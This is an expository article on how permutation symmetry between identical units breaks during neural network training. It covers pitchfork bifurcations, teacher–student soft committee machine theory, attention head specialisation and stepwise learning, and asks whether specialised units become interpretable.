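# Symmetry breaking during neural network training, and whether it makes modules interpretable

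## How identical parts of a network come to differ, and what it would mean to understand them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a few simple parts. Each copy, or unit, may be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head (the component of a language model that carries information from one word to another). Before training, the units in a layer are interchangeable because they have the same form and the same inputs, and no one has assigned them different roles. After training, they usually differ, and some respond to one kind of input or matter for one part of the task. Physicists call this kind of change symmetry breaking. Some researchers now also claim that a person can understand the resulting parts.

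A unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve, called the activation function. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (Tanaka and Kunin, 2021) describes as a measure of the discrepancy between the model's predictions and the truth. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient) and moves the weights a small step against the gradient. In practice, each step uses a gradient calculated from a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent. Theorists often let the steps shrink towards zero, so that the weights follow a smooth path called the gradient flow.

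### Why equal units stay equal

Take a network with two hidden units and a single output:

f(x) = v₁·σ(w₁·x) + v₂·σ(w₂·x)

Here x is the input, σ the activation function, w₁ and w₂ the incoming weights, and v₁ and v₂ the outgoing weights. Exchanging the two units, along with all their weights, reverses the order of the two terms but does not change their sum. This is called permutation symmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* defines symmetry as "invariance under a specified group of transformations", and here the transformations are reorderings of the units. The symmetry holds for a layer of any width, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which compute the same function.

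Suppose the two units have exactly equal weights. If e(x) is the rate at which the loss changes with the output, the gradient for w₁ is the average over the data of e(x)·v₁·σ′(w₁·x)·x, and the gradient for v₁ is the average of e(x)·σ(w₁·x). The formulas for the other unit are the same, with 2 in place of 1. Because the weights are equal, the gradients are too, so both units take the same step and stay equal throughout training. Random batches don't separate them, because both units see the same batch. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, can separate them, since it may switch off one and leave the other on.

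In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove that for any smooth loss with the symmetry, units that start equal stay equal under gradient flow. They also prove that units that start unequal never become exactly equal in finite time, although they may keep getting closer.

Two units are in a symmetric state when swapping them leaves the network's weights unchanged, which means the units have identical weights. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, measure how far a network is from this state by replacing both units with their average and taking the squared distance between the actual and averaged weights. This equals half the squared distance between the two units' weights. Under the strict definition, any difference breaks the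 symmetry, which would make the idea useless for real networks, because they start from random weights and so never begin in a symmetric state. Ziyin and colleagues therefore count a symmetry as broken only once the measured distance passes a threshold, between 0.05 and 0.2 in their experiments. For real networks, it is more useful to ask whether a small difference grows during training.

### When a small gap grows

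Let d be the gap between two nearly equal units, along the direction in which they part most readily. Swapping the units turns d into −d, and the law that governs d must look the same after the swap, so only odd powers of d can appear in it. The first two give

d′ = g·d − a·d³

where d′ is the change in the gap per training step, g is a growth rate and a is a positive number that limits the growth. When d is small the cubic term hardly matters. If g is below zero, the gap shrinks towards nothing. If g is above zero, the gap grows until the two terms balance, and it settles at √(g/a) or at −√(g/a), depending on which unit was ahead at the start. As g passes zero, one resting point becomes three, an unstable one in the middle with a stable one on each side. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of its diagram.

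If g and a are both 0.01, the gap settles at 1 unless it starts at exactly zero, where it stays. While the cubic term is negligible, the gap grows by a factor of about 2.7 every hundred steps. A gap that starts at 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about 1,150 steps to reach 0.1, and one that starts at 10⁻³ takes about 460. Starting with a gap a thousand times larger saves about 690 steps but doesn't change its final size. Dividing g by ten would multiply both times by ten.

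The growth rate g is positive when the loss falls as the units move apart and negative when the loss rises. A symmetric state with zero gradient and positive g is a saddle, a point where the gradient does not move the weights even though moving them in some direction would lower the loss. Training slows near a saddle before escaping it, so the loss curve shows a plateau, where the loss barely falls.

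A reader can check all this by hand on a loss function that Şimşek and colleagues use as an illustration. It has two weights and takes the value log(½((w₁+w₂−3)² + (w₁w₂−2)²) + 1), which is lowest when one weight is 1 and the other is 2, in either order. If m is the average of the two weights and d is the gap between them, then d′ = (m²−2)·d − ¼·d³, times a positive factor that affects only the speed. So g is negative while the average is below √2, about 1.41, and positive above it. Two small, slightly unequal weights first get closer together as they grow, then move apart once their average passes 1.41. When the average is 1.5, the gap settles at 1, which matches the minimum at 1 and 2. Two exactly equal weights stay equal and stop at the saddle, where both are about 1.44, so they never reach that minimum.

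A split therefore starts with a perturbation, meaning any small departure from exact symmetry or any disturbance of training, and the perturbation's size affects when the split becomes visible. Whether a small gap can grow at all depends on the sign of g, which is determined by the task, the data and the training rule. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight, and therefore the gap, by a fixed fraction at each step. This subtracts a constant from g, so enough weight decay keeps the units together. This agrees with the result in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) that permutation symmetry tends to make neurons into copies of each other.

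Noise that is independent of the gap between two units can start a split. But the noise of stochastic gradient descent vanishes when the units are equal. Noise that scales with the gap lowers the gap's typical growth rate, so it can undo a split that the noiseless equation would allow. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) shows this effect in a network with two hidden neurons, whose weights became identical during training on labels with random errors added. A higher learning rate or more noise strengthened the pull toward identical weights, up to a threshold.

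### Two ways to break a symmetry, and two kinds of transition

In the equation above the rule treats both units alike and only the outcome is lopsided. That is spontaneous symmetry breaking. Symmetry breaking is explicit when the rule itself favours one side, and the simplest way to write it, as in IIT Kharagpur's *Imperfect bifurcations*, is to add a constant h:

d′ = h + g·d − a·d³

Exact copies now separate without further help. With g at 0.01 and h at 10⁻⁵, a gap that starts at zero grows to 0.1 in about 460 steps. If g is −0.01 instead, the constant push holds the gap near 10⁻³, so the units stay almost alike. Designers break permutation symmetry explicitly when they give two units different inputs, wiring or learning rates. Random starting weights do not break it explicitly, because they make the units differ at the start but leave the training rule treating them the same way.

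Gradient descent can also break a symmetry of the loss by itself. Tanaka and Kunin study scale symmetry, which means that in a network with batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's activations), multiplying certain weights by a positive number leaves the output unchanged. They trained two copies of VGG11, an image classifier, one from standard starting weights and one from rescaled weights. Both copies began with the same loss, but their losses then followed different paths. Ordinary gradient descent does preserve permutation symmetry, as the two-unit calculation showed.

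Physicists describe a symmetry-breaking transition by an order parameter, a number that is zero in the symmetric state and nonzero once the symmetry is broken. In the example it is d. The critical point is the value of some control quantity at which the symmetric state stops being stable or preferred, here g = 0. In a continuous transition the order parameter grows from zero, as √(g/a) does, while in a first-order transition it jumps. The equation produces a jump if the cubic term changes sign and a fifth-power term limits the growth instead. Team Ocean's course notes, *Subcritical Pitchfork Bifurcation*, explain that for a range of g just below zero, both the symmetric state and a state with a large gap are stable, and the starting point determines which one the system reaches. A system in the symmetric state jumps to the large gap when g rises to zero, and if g then falls, the gap persists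 for a while before it collapses. This qualifies the lesson about perturbations, because near a first-order transition a small disturbance dies out and a large one can survive, so the size of the disturbance may decide whether the units split at all.

What is plotted on the horizontal axis also matters. Some theories describe the state a network settles into as the amount of training data increases, and find a critical amount at which the units begin to differ. Others follow a single network through training on fixed data. The pitchfork equation can describe both. If g rises through zero as data accumulate, the final gap grows continuously from zero once the data pass the critical amount. If g is fixed at 0.01, a gap that starts at 10⁻⁶ takes 1,150 steps to reach 0.1 but only about 300 more to reach 0.9. This looks like a jump on a plot, although nothing in the equation is discontinuous.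 A sudden change during training is therefore weak evidence for a first-order transition.

In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) fits a set of cluster centres to a network's internal activations and derives the pitchfork equation for them, with noise added. The growth rate depends on how far a measure of the fit's sharpness exceeds a critical value. When the sharpness crosses that value, the state with all centres in one place becomes unstable, but the centres may take anywhere from almost no time to thousands of steps to spread visibly. Yang uses this waiting time to explain grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.

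Researchers disagree about how literally to take the physics. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), its direct application to neural networks began in earnest in the 1990s. The paper also cites a warning from Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor for a change of regime in training. This warning applies fully to a step in a loss curve, but less to theories about the amount of data, many of which describe a network that has settled into a statistical equilibrium.

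### Modules, specialisation and legibility

A module is a unit or group of units that does an identifiable share of the network's work with limited dependence on the rest. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) divides research on finding modules into structural and functional approaches. Structural approaches use the weights and define modules as groups of units with dense connections within each group and sparse connections between groups. Functional approaches use activations and the information they carry, and define a module as a group with its own job, regardless of how its units are connected.

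Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether structural modularity leads to functional modularity. They built a network from two groups of 25 neurons and gave each group its own image of a handwritten digit. Each group had to recognise its digit and also needed one bit of information about the other. They then varied p, the fraction of possible connections present between the groups. The standard score for structural modularity here is Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the groups have no connections. They measured specialisation by how well a second network could read each digit from each group, how much performance fell when they silenced a group, and how each group's activity varied with each digit. Specialisation was weak even with Q above 0.4, which means fewer than about one in nine of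 the possible connections, and rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. The network and task are simple, but the result is enough to refute the general rule that groups with separate wiring take on separate functions.

Units or modules are specialised when they respond to, or are needed for, different parts of the task. A unit or module can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other, and neuroscientists trust the second more. Their standard test is double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse.

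Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied the test to recurrent networks (networks that feed their own state back in at each time step) trained on eleven cognitive tasks. For two tasks with no shared computation, they tried to separate the work first by neuron and then by subspace, a set of directions in the layer's activity that may cut across all the neurons. In networks with the activation function tanh, assigning neurons to tasks gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. Rotating the axes raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47. So a network can divide tasks between subspaces even when no individual neuron specialises in either task. This method is harder to use for interpreting an unfamiliar network, because the experimenters had to know the two tasks in advance and train the map that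 separated them.

A module is interpretable when a person can state its function and confirm the statement with tests that could have failed. A module can be specialised without being interpretable. If silencing a group of units destroys a model's ability to use French but leaves its English intact, the group is specialised, but nobody yet knows what it computes. A guess such as "it stores French verb endings" would have to predict which sentences the model would then get wrong and which it would still handle. Saha and colleagues set out to find separable functions and do not claim to have recovered individual features.

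### Three claims that need separate evidence

A symmetry can break without the resulting parts specialising, and parts can specialise without being legible. Two units with identical incoming weights but outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.7 have broken the permutation symmetry, yet they respond identically to every input. As Şimşek and colleagues show, a single unit with an outgoing weight of 1 could replace them both. The imaginary French group, by contrast, would be specialised but not legible.

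Ziyin and colleagues make the broadest claim about symmetry, proposing that the breaking and restoration of parameter symmetries "primarily" determine how learning unfolds in stages, how complex the learned function becomes and how representations form. They argue for this hypothesis from earlier results and some experiments, and they describe training as movement between saddle points. The hypothesis does not depend on anyone being able to say what the resulting units do.

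The strongest evidence that parts of a network specialise comes from small models that theorists can solve. Many of these use a teacher–student set-up, in which one network learns from the outputs of another whose weights are known. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) derives a continuous transition from an unspecialised to a specialised phase as the amount of data grows. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), the order parameter also stays at zero until the dataset reaches a critical size. Neurons that align with the target then receive disproportionately large updates, which increases the differences between neurons. There is less evidence from language models. *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (2026) reports that single nodes and attention heads take on parts of a classification task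 even under deterministic training, but this result comes from one pre-trained architecture, one small dataset and one task.

Yang comes closest to linking symmetry breaking with interpretability. Yang studies a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a large dictionary. Yang reports that the atoms take on their identities in a collective symmetry breaking early in training, and that an atom's purity soon afterwards (roughly, how consistently it picks out a single part of speech) helps to predict its final purity. The language model was frozen throughout, so only the autoencoder's parts were differentiating. This leaves open whether a model's own units become interpretable as they differentiate. Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, is a reason to doubt it, because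 it leaves single units responding to several unrelated things.

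## The view that units specialise at a critical amount of data

Physicists can solve one kind of small network almost completely. They can calculate how many examples its units need before they stop being alike, and whether the change is gradual or sudden. Most of these calculations average over all possible networks instead of following a single one through training, which makes the results precise but limits what we can learn from them about real training.

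### A student and a teacher

The network is called the soft committee machine. It has N inputs, K hidden units and one output. Every hidden unit feeds the output with the same fixed weight, so training changes only the incoming weights. For an input ξ, which is a list of N numbers, the output is

y(ξ) = (1/√K) · Σᵢ g(Jᵢ·ξ/√N)

where Jᵢ is the list of incoming weights of unit i, g is the activation function and the sum runs over the K units. The network has full permutation symmetry.

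A teacher network of the same design supplies the correct answers. Its weight lists B₁ to B_K point in directions at right angles to one another, and the inputs are random numbers with no structure of their own. The student learns from P examples. Theorists number the student's units so that each is paired with the teacher unit it resembles most, and then describe the student by two overlaps:

R = Jᵢ·Bᵢ/N, and S = Jᵢ·Bⱼ/N for j ≠ i

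R is the overlap between a student unit's weights and those of its own teacher unit, and S is the overlap with each of the other teacher units. Every weight vector has length √N, so an overlap of 1 means a perfect copy and an overlap of 0 means no relation. The order parameter is Δ = R − S.

A student with Δ = 0 need not be in the symmetric state defined earlier, in which units have identical weights. When K is large, each unspecialised unit has an overlap of about 1/K with every teacher unit. With K = 10, these ten overlaps of 0.1 account for only a tenth of the unit's squared length. The rest lies in directions irrelevant to the task, which differ from unit to unit. So the units already have different weights, but Δ is 0 because none of them is closer to one teacher unit than to another.

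### What the replica method computes

The calculation gives every possible student a probability proportional to exp(−βPε), where ε is the student's average error on the P examples and β is called the inverse temperature. When β is large, almost all the probability falls on students that fit the examples closely. Lowering β shifts probability towards students that fit badly, as making training noisier would. These probabilities form what physicists call the equilibrium distribution, which a suitably noisy training process would settle into if it ran for long enough.

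The next step is to group the students by their overlaps, R and S. The probability of each group depends on how well its students fit the data and how many students it contains. Specialised students fit better, but they are rare because each of their units has to point in a particular direction. The free energy combines fit and number into one quantity, and a typical student has the overlaps that minimise it. Each extra example increases the penalty for a bad fit without changing the number of students in each group, so more data favour specialisation.

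The free energy contains the logarithm of Z, the sum of exp(−βPε) over all students. Physicists need the average of this logarithm over random training sets, which is harder to calculate than the average of a power of Z. If n is a whole number, Zⁿ describes n copies of the student, called replicas, that all learn from the same examples. The replica method calculates the average of Zⁿ for whole numbers, extends the formula to fractional n, and takes its slope at n = 0, which equals the average logarithm. Physicists usually also assume that the replicas are interchangeable. Neither the extension to fractional n nor this assumption is rigorous in general, but *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) justified the approach for a two-layer committee machine under a technical assumption.

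### Sigmoidal units jump

*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) solved the case of S-shaped (sigmoidal) activation functions at high temperature, where β is close to zero and the replicas are not needed. It measured the amount of data by α = βP/(NK). With two hidden units, Δ is zero up to α ≈ 23.7 and then grows continuously, as the square root of the distance from that point. Because α includes β, the number of examples per weight at that point is 23.7/β, which would be 237 at β = 0.1.

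With three or more units the transition is first-order. For K = 5, a specialised solution first appears at α ≈ 44.3 and becomes the preferred one at 46.6, but the unspecialised solution remains locally stable until 62.8. A student that starts unspecialised can therefore stay that way with up to 35 per cent more data than the critical amount.

Biehl and colleagues trace the difference to symmetry. With two units, exchanging R and S only changes which student unit is paired with which teacher unit, so Δ and −Δ are equivalent, as in the pitchfork equation. With three or more units, R describes one overlap and S describes several, so exchanging them produces a different state. The lack of this symmetry permits a jump but does not force one, since Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, found continuous transitions for any number of ReLU units.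 (ReLU is an activation function that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.)

The metastable state matters more as the network gets wider. For very large K, the specialised solution becomes the preferred one at α ≈ 69.1, but the unspecialised one remains metastable until α = 4πK. With 100 units, 4πK is about 1,257, or 18 times the critical amount. The preferred state changes at a number of training examples proportional to NK/β, but the unspecialised state disappears only at a number proportional to NK²/β.

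These results are exact only at high temperature. Simulations at β = 0.8, with 50 inputs and two or four hidden units, agreed with them qualitatively. A second paper, *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* by Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, used the replica method to treat very wide networks at any temperature. The transition was again first-order, and the unspecialised state stayed locally stable however much data the student had. As β grows without limit, the preferred student goes from poor to perfect performance when the number of examples equals the number of weights.

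### ReLU units separate gradually

The activation function changes this picture. Afanah and Rosenow, in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, carried out the corresponding replica calculation for ReLU units. They define α as P/(NK), the number of examples per weight, without the factor β. Besides Δ, they use a second order parameter, δ, which is larger the more closely two replicas agree on which unit does which job. Near the transition both are small, and the free energy is approximately

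f = constant − c₁δ² + c₂Δ² − c₃Δ⁴ + Δ²δ

Setting the slope with respect to δ to zero gives δ = Δ²/(2c₁). Substituting this back leaves a formula in Δ alone:

f = constant + c₂Δ² + c₄Δ⁴, with c₄ = 1/(4c₁) − c₃

The coefficient c₄ is positive near the transition, so this is the same pitchfork bifurcation as before, with −c₂ as the growth rate and the amount of data as the control quantity. The units stay unspecialised while c₂ is positive, and once c₂ is negative, f is lowest at Δ² = −c₂/(2c₄).

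The coefficient c₂ equals 1 − α/α_c, which changes sign at

α_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

Just above this point, Δ grows as (α − α_c)^½. For β = 5, the formula gives α_c ≈ 1.83, and Δ would be about 0.09 with one per cent more data than the critical amount and about 0.18 with four per cent more. A network with 1,000 inputs and 10 hidden units has 10,000 weights, so it would need about 18,300 examples. This is only an illustration, because the formula assumes that K is large (though much smaller than N). With less noise, the student needs less data to specialise, but even without noise (as β grows without limit) α_c is 0.57, or about 5,700 examples for the same network.

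Below α_c the student's error on new inputs is 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, regardless of α and β. The student has already learned what the teacher units have in common, which takes far fewer examples than specialising, and more data do not help until the units can specialise. Above α_c the error falls, at first in proportion to the amount of data beyond α_c. With 100,000 examples and β = 5, the formulas for large α give a Δ of about 0.96 and an error of about 0.01.

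### Does a copied unit count as a legible one?

As Δ approaches 1, each student unit copies one teacher unit. Someone who knows the teacher can then say what a given student unit does, for example that it computes the same function as teacher unit 7. They can test this by replacing the student unit with teacher unit 7 and checking that the output stays the same. This is the best case for the claim that units become interpretable as they specialise.

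But R, S and Δ can only be calculated if the teacher's units are known, and a real dataset does not come with a list of the units that produced it. Even with such a list, matching a student unit to "teacher unit 7" would identify it without relating it to anything a person already understands, because the teacher's weights are random numbers. The model shows that a network can recover the parts of its target, but whether those parts mean anything to a person depends on the target.

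The result also depends on the student having as many units as the teacher. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) analyses what happens when it has fewer. Each student unit still specialises in one teacher unit, but it also keeps a substantial overlap with the teacher units that no student unit has copied. With ten student units and eleven teacher units, the paper's approximate formulas give each student unit an overlap of about 0.99 with its own teacher unit and about 0.10 with the eleventh. Someone who labelled each student unit by its best match would get ten nearly correct labels but miss the eleventh teacher unit, because a little of it is in each of the ten student units.

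A low error does not establish a one-to-one match either. Oostwal and colleagues found that, with enough data, the ReLU network has two competing states that specialise in different ways but perform similarly on new inputs. In the limit of a very wide hidden layer, the two states perform equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the error alone which one the network is in.

### From equilibrium to training

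Gradient descent does not sample networks from an equilibrium distribution, so it may never reach the state that these calculations identify as typical. Saad and Solla studied training directly, using online learning, in which the student uses each example only once. They derived equations for how the student's overlaps change as examples arrive, which are exact for very large N.

In the main example, a student with three sigmoidal units learns from a teacher with three. The student soon reaches a plateau where every student unit has the same overlap, about 0.26, with every teacher unit. The predicted error there is 0.0203 for small learning rates. The plateau surrounds an unstable fixed point. If one overlap rises slightly and the others fall to compensate, the gap between them grows exponentially, and each student unit ends up copying a different teacher unit. At first this growth doesn't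 change the error, so the units are already separating while the loss curve is still flat.

Saad and Solla found that the time on the plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate when that rate is small. By their formula for three units, a gap grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 217·N examples at a learning rate of 0.1, or every 217,000 examples if N is 1,000. They started their simulations from overlaps no larger than 10⁻¹², and a gap of 10⁻¹² takes about 25 of these periods to reach 0.1. Random starting weights produce overlaps of around 1/√N, or about 0.03 for N = 1,000, and a gap of 0.03 reaches 0.1 in little more than one period. The plateau in their example is therefore very long partly because they chose such small starting values.

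The online plateau and the metastable state of the equilibrium theory both come from permutation symmetry. Ahr and colleagues checked whether the equilibrium theory also describes ordinary training by using stochastic gradient descent to train a network with 150 inputs and ten hidden units on a fixed set of 7,500 examples. They recorded the training error and the error on new inputs whenever a run reached a plateau. At small enough learning rates, most of these pairs lay close to one of the theory's two curves, one for specialised students and one for unspecialised students. At learning rates of about 2 and above, some lay well off both curves. This is good evidence that the two kinds of state exist in practice. It does not confirm the critical amount of data, and Ahr and colleagues warn against expecting the location of a sharp transition to carry over to gradient descent.

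Changing the learning rule can also remove the plateau. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada compared ordinary gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step according to how strongly a change in the weights alters the network's output. With ordinary gradient descent, the student took longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's units were more similar. Natural gradient descent with a very low learning rate produced no plateau, however similar the teacher's units were. So a long stretch without specialisation does not by itself show that the student lacks data.

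### Enough data, but no efficient way to use them

Even when the data determine the teacher's units, an efficient algorithm may fail to find them. Theorists call the difference between the amount of data that suffices in principle and the amount an efficient algorithm needs a statistical-to-computational gap. Aubin and colleagues found such a gap in the committee machine. They used approximate message passing, an iterative method that theorists often treat as a benchmark for what efficient algorithms can do. In some regimes it failed to reach a low error that was possible in principle, which they took as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm would succeed there.

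*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) relates the size of the gap to the activation function g. The exponent is the smallest whole number b for which the average of g(z)ᵇ·(z² − 1) is not zero, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For ReLU, the exponent is 1. For the sigmoidal function used in 1998, it is 2, because the contributions from positive and negative inputs cancel when b = 1 but not when the function is squared.

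In wide networks, the best possible estimator specialises once the number of examples slightly exceeds the number of weights, NK. When the exponent is 1, message passing also specialises at a number of examples proportional to NK. When it is 2 or more, message passing stays unspecialised at any number of examples that grows more slowly than NK^1.5. Defilippis and colleagues prove that for activation functions with the same output for z and −z, the number of examples required grows as N times K raised to the exponent. If this also holds more generally, which is an open question, sigmoidal units would need on the order of NK² examples. That matches where the metastable state disappears in the 1998 calculation, but the two calculations make different assumptions about noise, so the match supports the more general result without proving it.

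Their definition of specialisation also does not require a one-to-one match between the estimator's units and the teacher's. An estimator counts as specialised as soon as it captures any difference between the teacher's units, even if each of its own units still mixes several teacher units. Passing this threshold is therefore not enough to make single units interpretable.

Gradient descent can need more data than the best efficient algorithm, where *efficient* means that the running time does not explode as the problem grows. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) measures how much data a network needs before its weights correlate at all with the directions that matter to the target. A network with a single neuron needed about 12 times as much as the best efficient algorithm. The paper explains the gap through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the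 loss, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. Gradient descent begins to learn features only when there are enough data for an informative direction to stand out in the Hessian, and relying on the Hessian does not make the best use of the data.

Width delays specialisation further. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies online learning in networks whose number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. At this stage it recovers the teacher's weights only up to a rotation, so its units jointly carry the right information but no single unit matches a teacher unit. The error has already fallen in two stages by then, but a person who inspected the units one at a time would find almost no sign of what the network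 had learned.

The number of steps before units specialise is proportional to kʳ/(log k)ʳ⁻², where r is the degree of the first term above the quadratic in the activation function's polynomial expansion. This degree is 3 for the sigmoidal function and 4 for ReLU. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and ignoring constant factors, specialisation takes about 140 million steps for sigmoidal units and about 21 billion for ReLU. Each step uses a new example, so the network needs as many examples as steps, far more than its one million weights. ReLU is slower here, although it was the easier case for message passing. Which activation function specialises more readily therefore depends on the algorithm and the width.

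### Attention heads

These models have one hidden layer and do not process language. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, extend the approach to attention heads. They trained a small version of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, from scratch on datasets of different sizes, and measured how often the best head in each model linked a word to the word it depends on grammatically. This score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the model's error changed abruptly over the same range. The finding is also relevant to legibility, because linguists had defined these grammatical relations independently of the model. But the score covers only the best head, so it does not show what the other heads do.

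A sharp rise in a finite model does not prove that there is a phase transition, so Catteau and colleagues solve a simpler problem in which attention heads must find the one informative item in a sequence of otherwise random items. In this model, the heads begin to align with hidden features of the data at a critical number of examples, where the error curve has a true kink. The derivation assumes that replicas are interchangeable, which nobody has proved for this problem, although simulations support the results.

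With few examples and little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the solved model also has a phase in which the heads have learned no distinct features but differ because they have fitted accidental patterns in the training examples. The permutation symmetry has broken without producing specialisation, so seeing two heads attend to different words is not enough to conclude that they have different functions. With more data, the heads do specialise. If the hidden features differ in strength, Catteau and colleagues find several critical amounts of data instead of one, and the heads learn the strongest feature first and the weaker ones later.

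## The view that training is a sequence of broken symmetries

When a network trains on a fixed dataset, its loss often stays flat for a while, drops, and then stays flat again. One theory is that each drop occurs when the network leaves a symmetric state and moves towards a less symmetric one. On this view, the units become different from each other a few at a time, rather than all at one critical point as in the committee machine, and the network computes a more complicated function each time.

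### Jumps between symmetry groups

Ziyin and colleagues hypothesize that learning is dominated by jumps between symmetry groups. The symmetry group of a state is the set of transformations that leave its weights unchanged. A jump can go from a larger group to a smaller one (symmetry breaking) or the reverse (restoration). For example, if a layer has four identical units, all 24 ways of reordering them leave the weights unchanged. Once one unit's weights diverge from the others', only the 6 reorderings of the remaining three do. Each jump also changes what the network can compute. Four identical units compute the same function as a single unit with four times the outgoing weight, and after one diverges, the layer is equivalent to a layer of two units.

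Ziyin and colleagues detect a jump using the squared distance from the symmetric state described earlier, which they write as Δ^G for a symmetry group G. A layer of 64 units contains 2,016 pairs, so they sort the units by the size of their weights and compare only neighbours, which leaves 63 distances to follow.

In their main teacher–student experiment, both networks have five layers of 64 tanh units. The student started with weights near zero, which made the average distance between pairs about 10⁻⁴, and trained on 300 examples for 50,000 steps without weight decay. Ziyin and colleagues marked each moment when a pair's distance passed the threshold. These moments coincided with periods when the loss fell quickly, and the loss was flat when no pair was separating. They repeated the experiment with quadratic and sine activation functions. They conclude that symmetry breaking is "potentially"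 the cause of the stepwise learning.

The caution is justified, because the threshold is an absolute distance. Suppose two units have incoming weights in the same direction, with lengths 0.0001 and 0.0002, and training makes both 5,000 times longer, so that their lengths become 0.5 and 1. Δ^G rises from almost nothing to 0.125, passing a threshold of 0.1, but the weights still point the same way and one set is still twice as long as the other. A network that starts near zero can't reduce its loss until its weights grow, so some loss drops would coincide with threshold crossings even if the weights only grew in length. The angle between two units' incoming weights would better measure whether the units had taken on different roles.

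### How units come back together

Weight decay restores symmetry because it shrinks the difference between two units at every step, as the equation for the gap showed. It adds γ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and the difference between the units contributes exactly Δ^G to that sum. Near the symmetric state, the units therefore separate only if doing so lowers the error by more than γΔ^G.

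Gradient noise can have a similar effect. Ziyin and colleagues describe stochastic gradient descent as minimising, approximately,

error + γ·‖θ‖² + T·Tr Σ

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, T is the learning rate divided by the batch size, and Tr Σ is the variance of the gradient from batch to batch, summed over all the weights. In symmetric states the gradient varies in fewer directions, so Ziyin and colleagues compare them to cold places, towards which randomly moving particles tend to drift. They acknowledge that this is an intuition and that nobody has yet worked it out formally.

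To test what determines how much symmetry survives, Ziyin and colleagues also trained students with weight decay and counted how many of the 63 neighbouring pairs ended up closer than 0.1. The count rose when they added noise to the labels, made the inputs weaker, or used a teacher with fewer units. A small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) behaved the same way. The researchers conjecture that, under weight decay or gradient noise, two units must either become identical or stay at least some minimum distance apart, and they prove a special case. If the conjecture holds in general, a layer would have room for only a limited number of distinct units, however wide it was. That number would depend on the task and the training rule, and adding units would mostly add copies.

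An earlier paper solved one competition between data and weight decay exactly. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, studied linear networks, whose units have no activation function. Their order parameter b is the size of the last layer's weights relative to the width of the network. When b is zero the network outputs zero for every input. In a simplified version of their calculation, with D hidden layers and most constants set to 1, the loss for positive b is

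b^(2D+2) − b^(D+1) + γb²

plus a constant. With one hidden layer this becomes b⁴ − (1 − γ)b², which is the pitchfork again. As γ falls below 1, the best b grows continuously from zero as √((1 − γ)/2). With two hidden layers the loss is b⁶ − b³ + γb². Near zero the last term is the largest, so b = 0 is always a local minimum, and a network there needs a push to leave. A better minimum exists only when γ is below about 0.47, and at that point the best b jumps from 0 to 0.63. Ziyin and Ueda prove that the transition is second-order (continuous) with one hidden layer and first-order with more. In their simulations it occurred at a γ of about 0.45 with one hidden layer and about 0.15 with two.

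This result is precise, but it doesn't concern how units specialize. The theorem compares the best possible networks at different strengths of weight decay and does not follow one network through training. The symmetry is the freedom to change the sign of b, and a nonzero b means only that the network has learned something. The paper is still relevant to plateaus during training. When Ziyin and Ueda trained networks from near zero with added noise, the loss of those with more than one hidden layer rose slightly before it fell, as it would if the networks had to climb out of a local minimum. A plateau in a loss curve may therefore be a local minimum rather than a saddle.

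### A narrow network inside a wide one

The hypothesis of Ziyin and colleagues doesn't explain why units would separate in stages instead of all at once, since random starting weights make them all slightly different from the beginning. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, propose a mechanism for this staged separation that applies to hidden neurons, convolutional kernels and attention heads.

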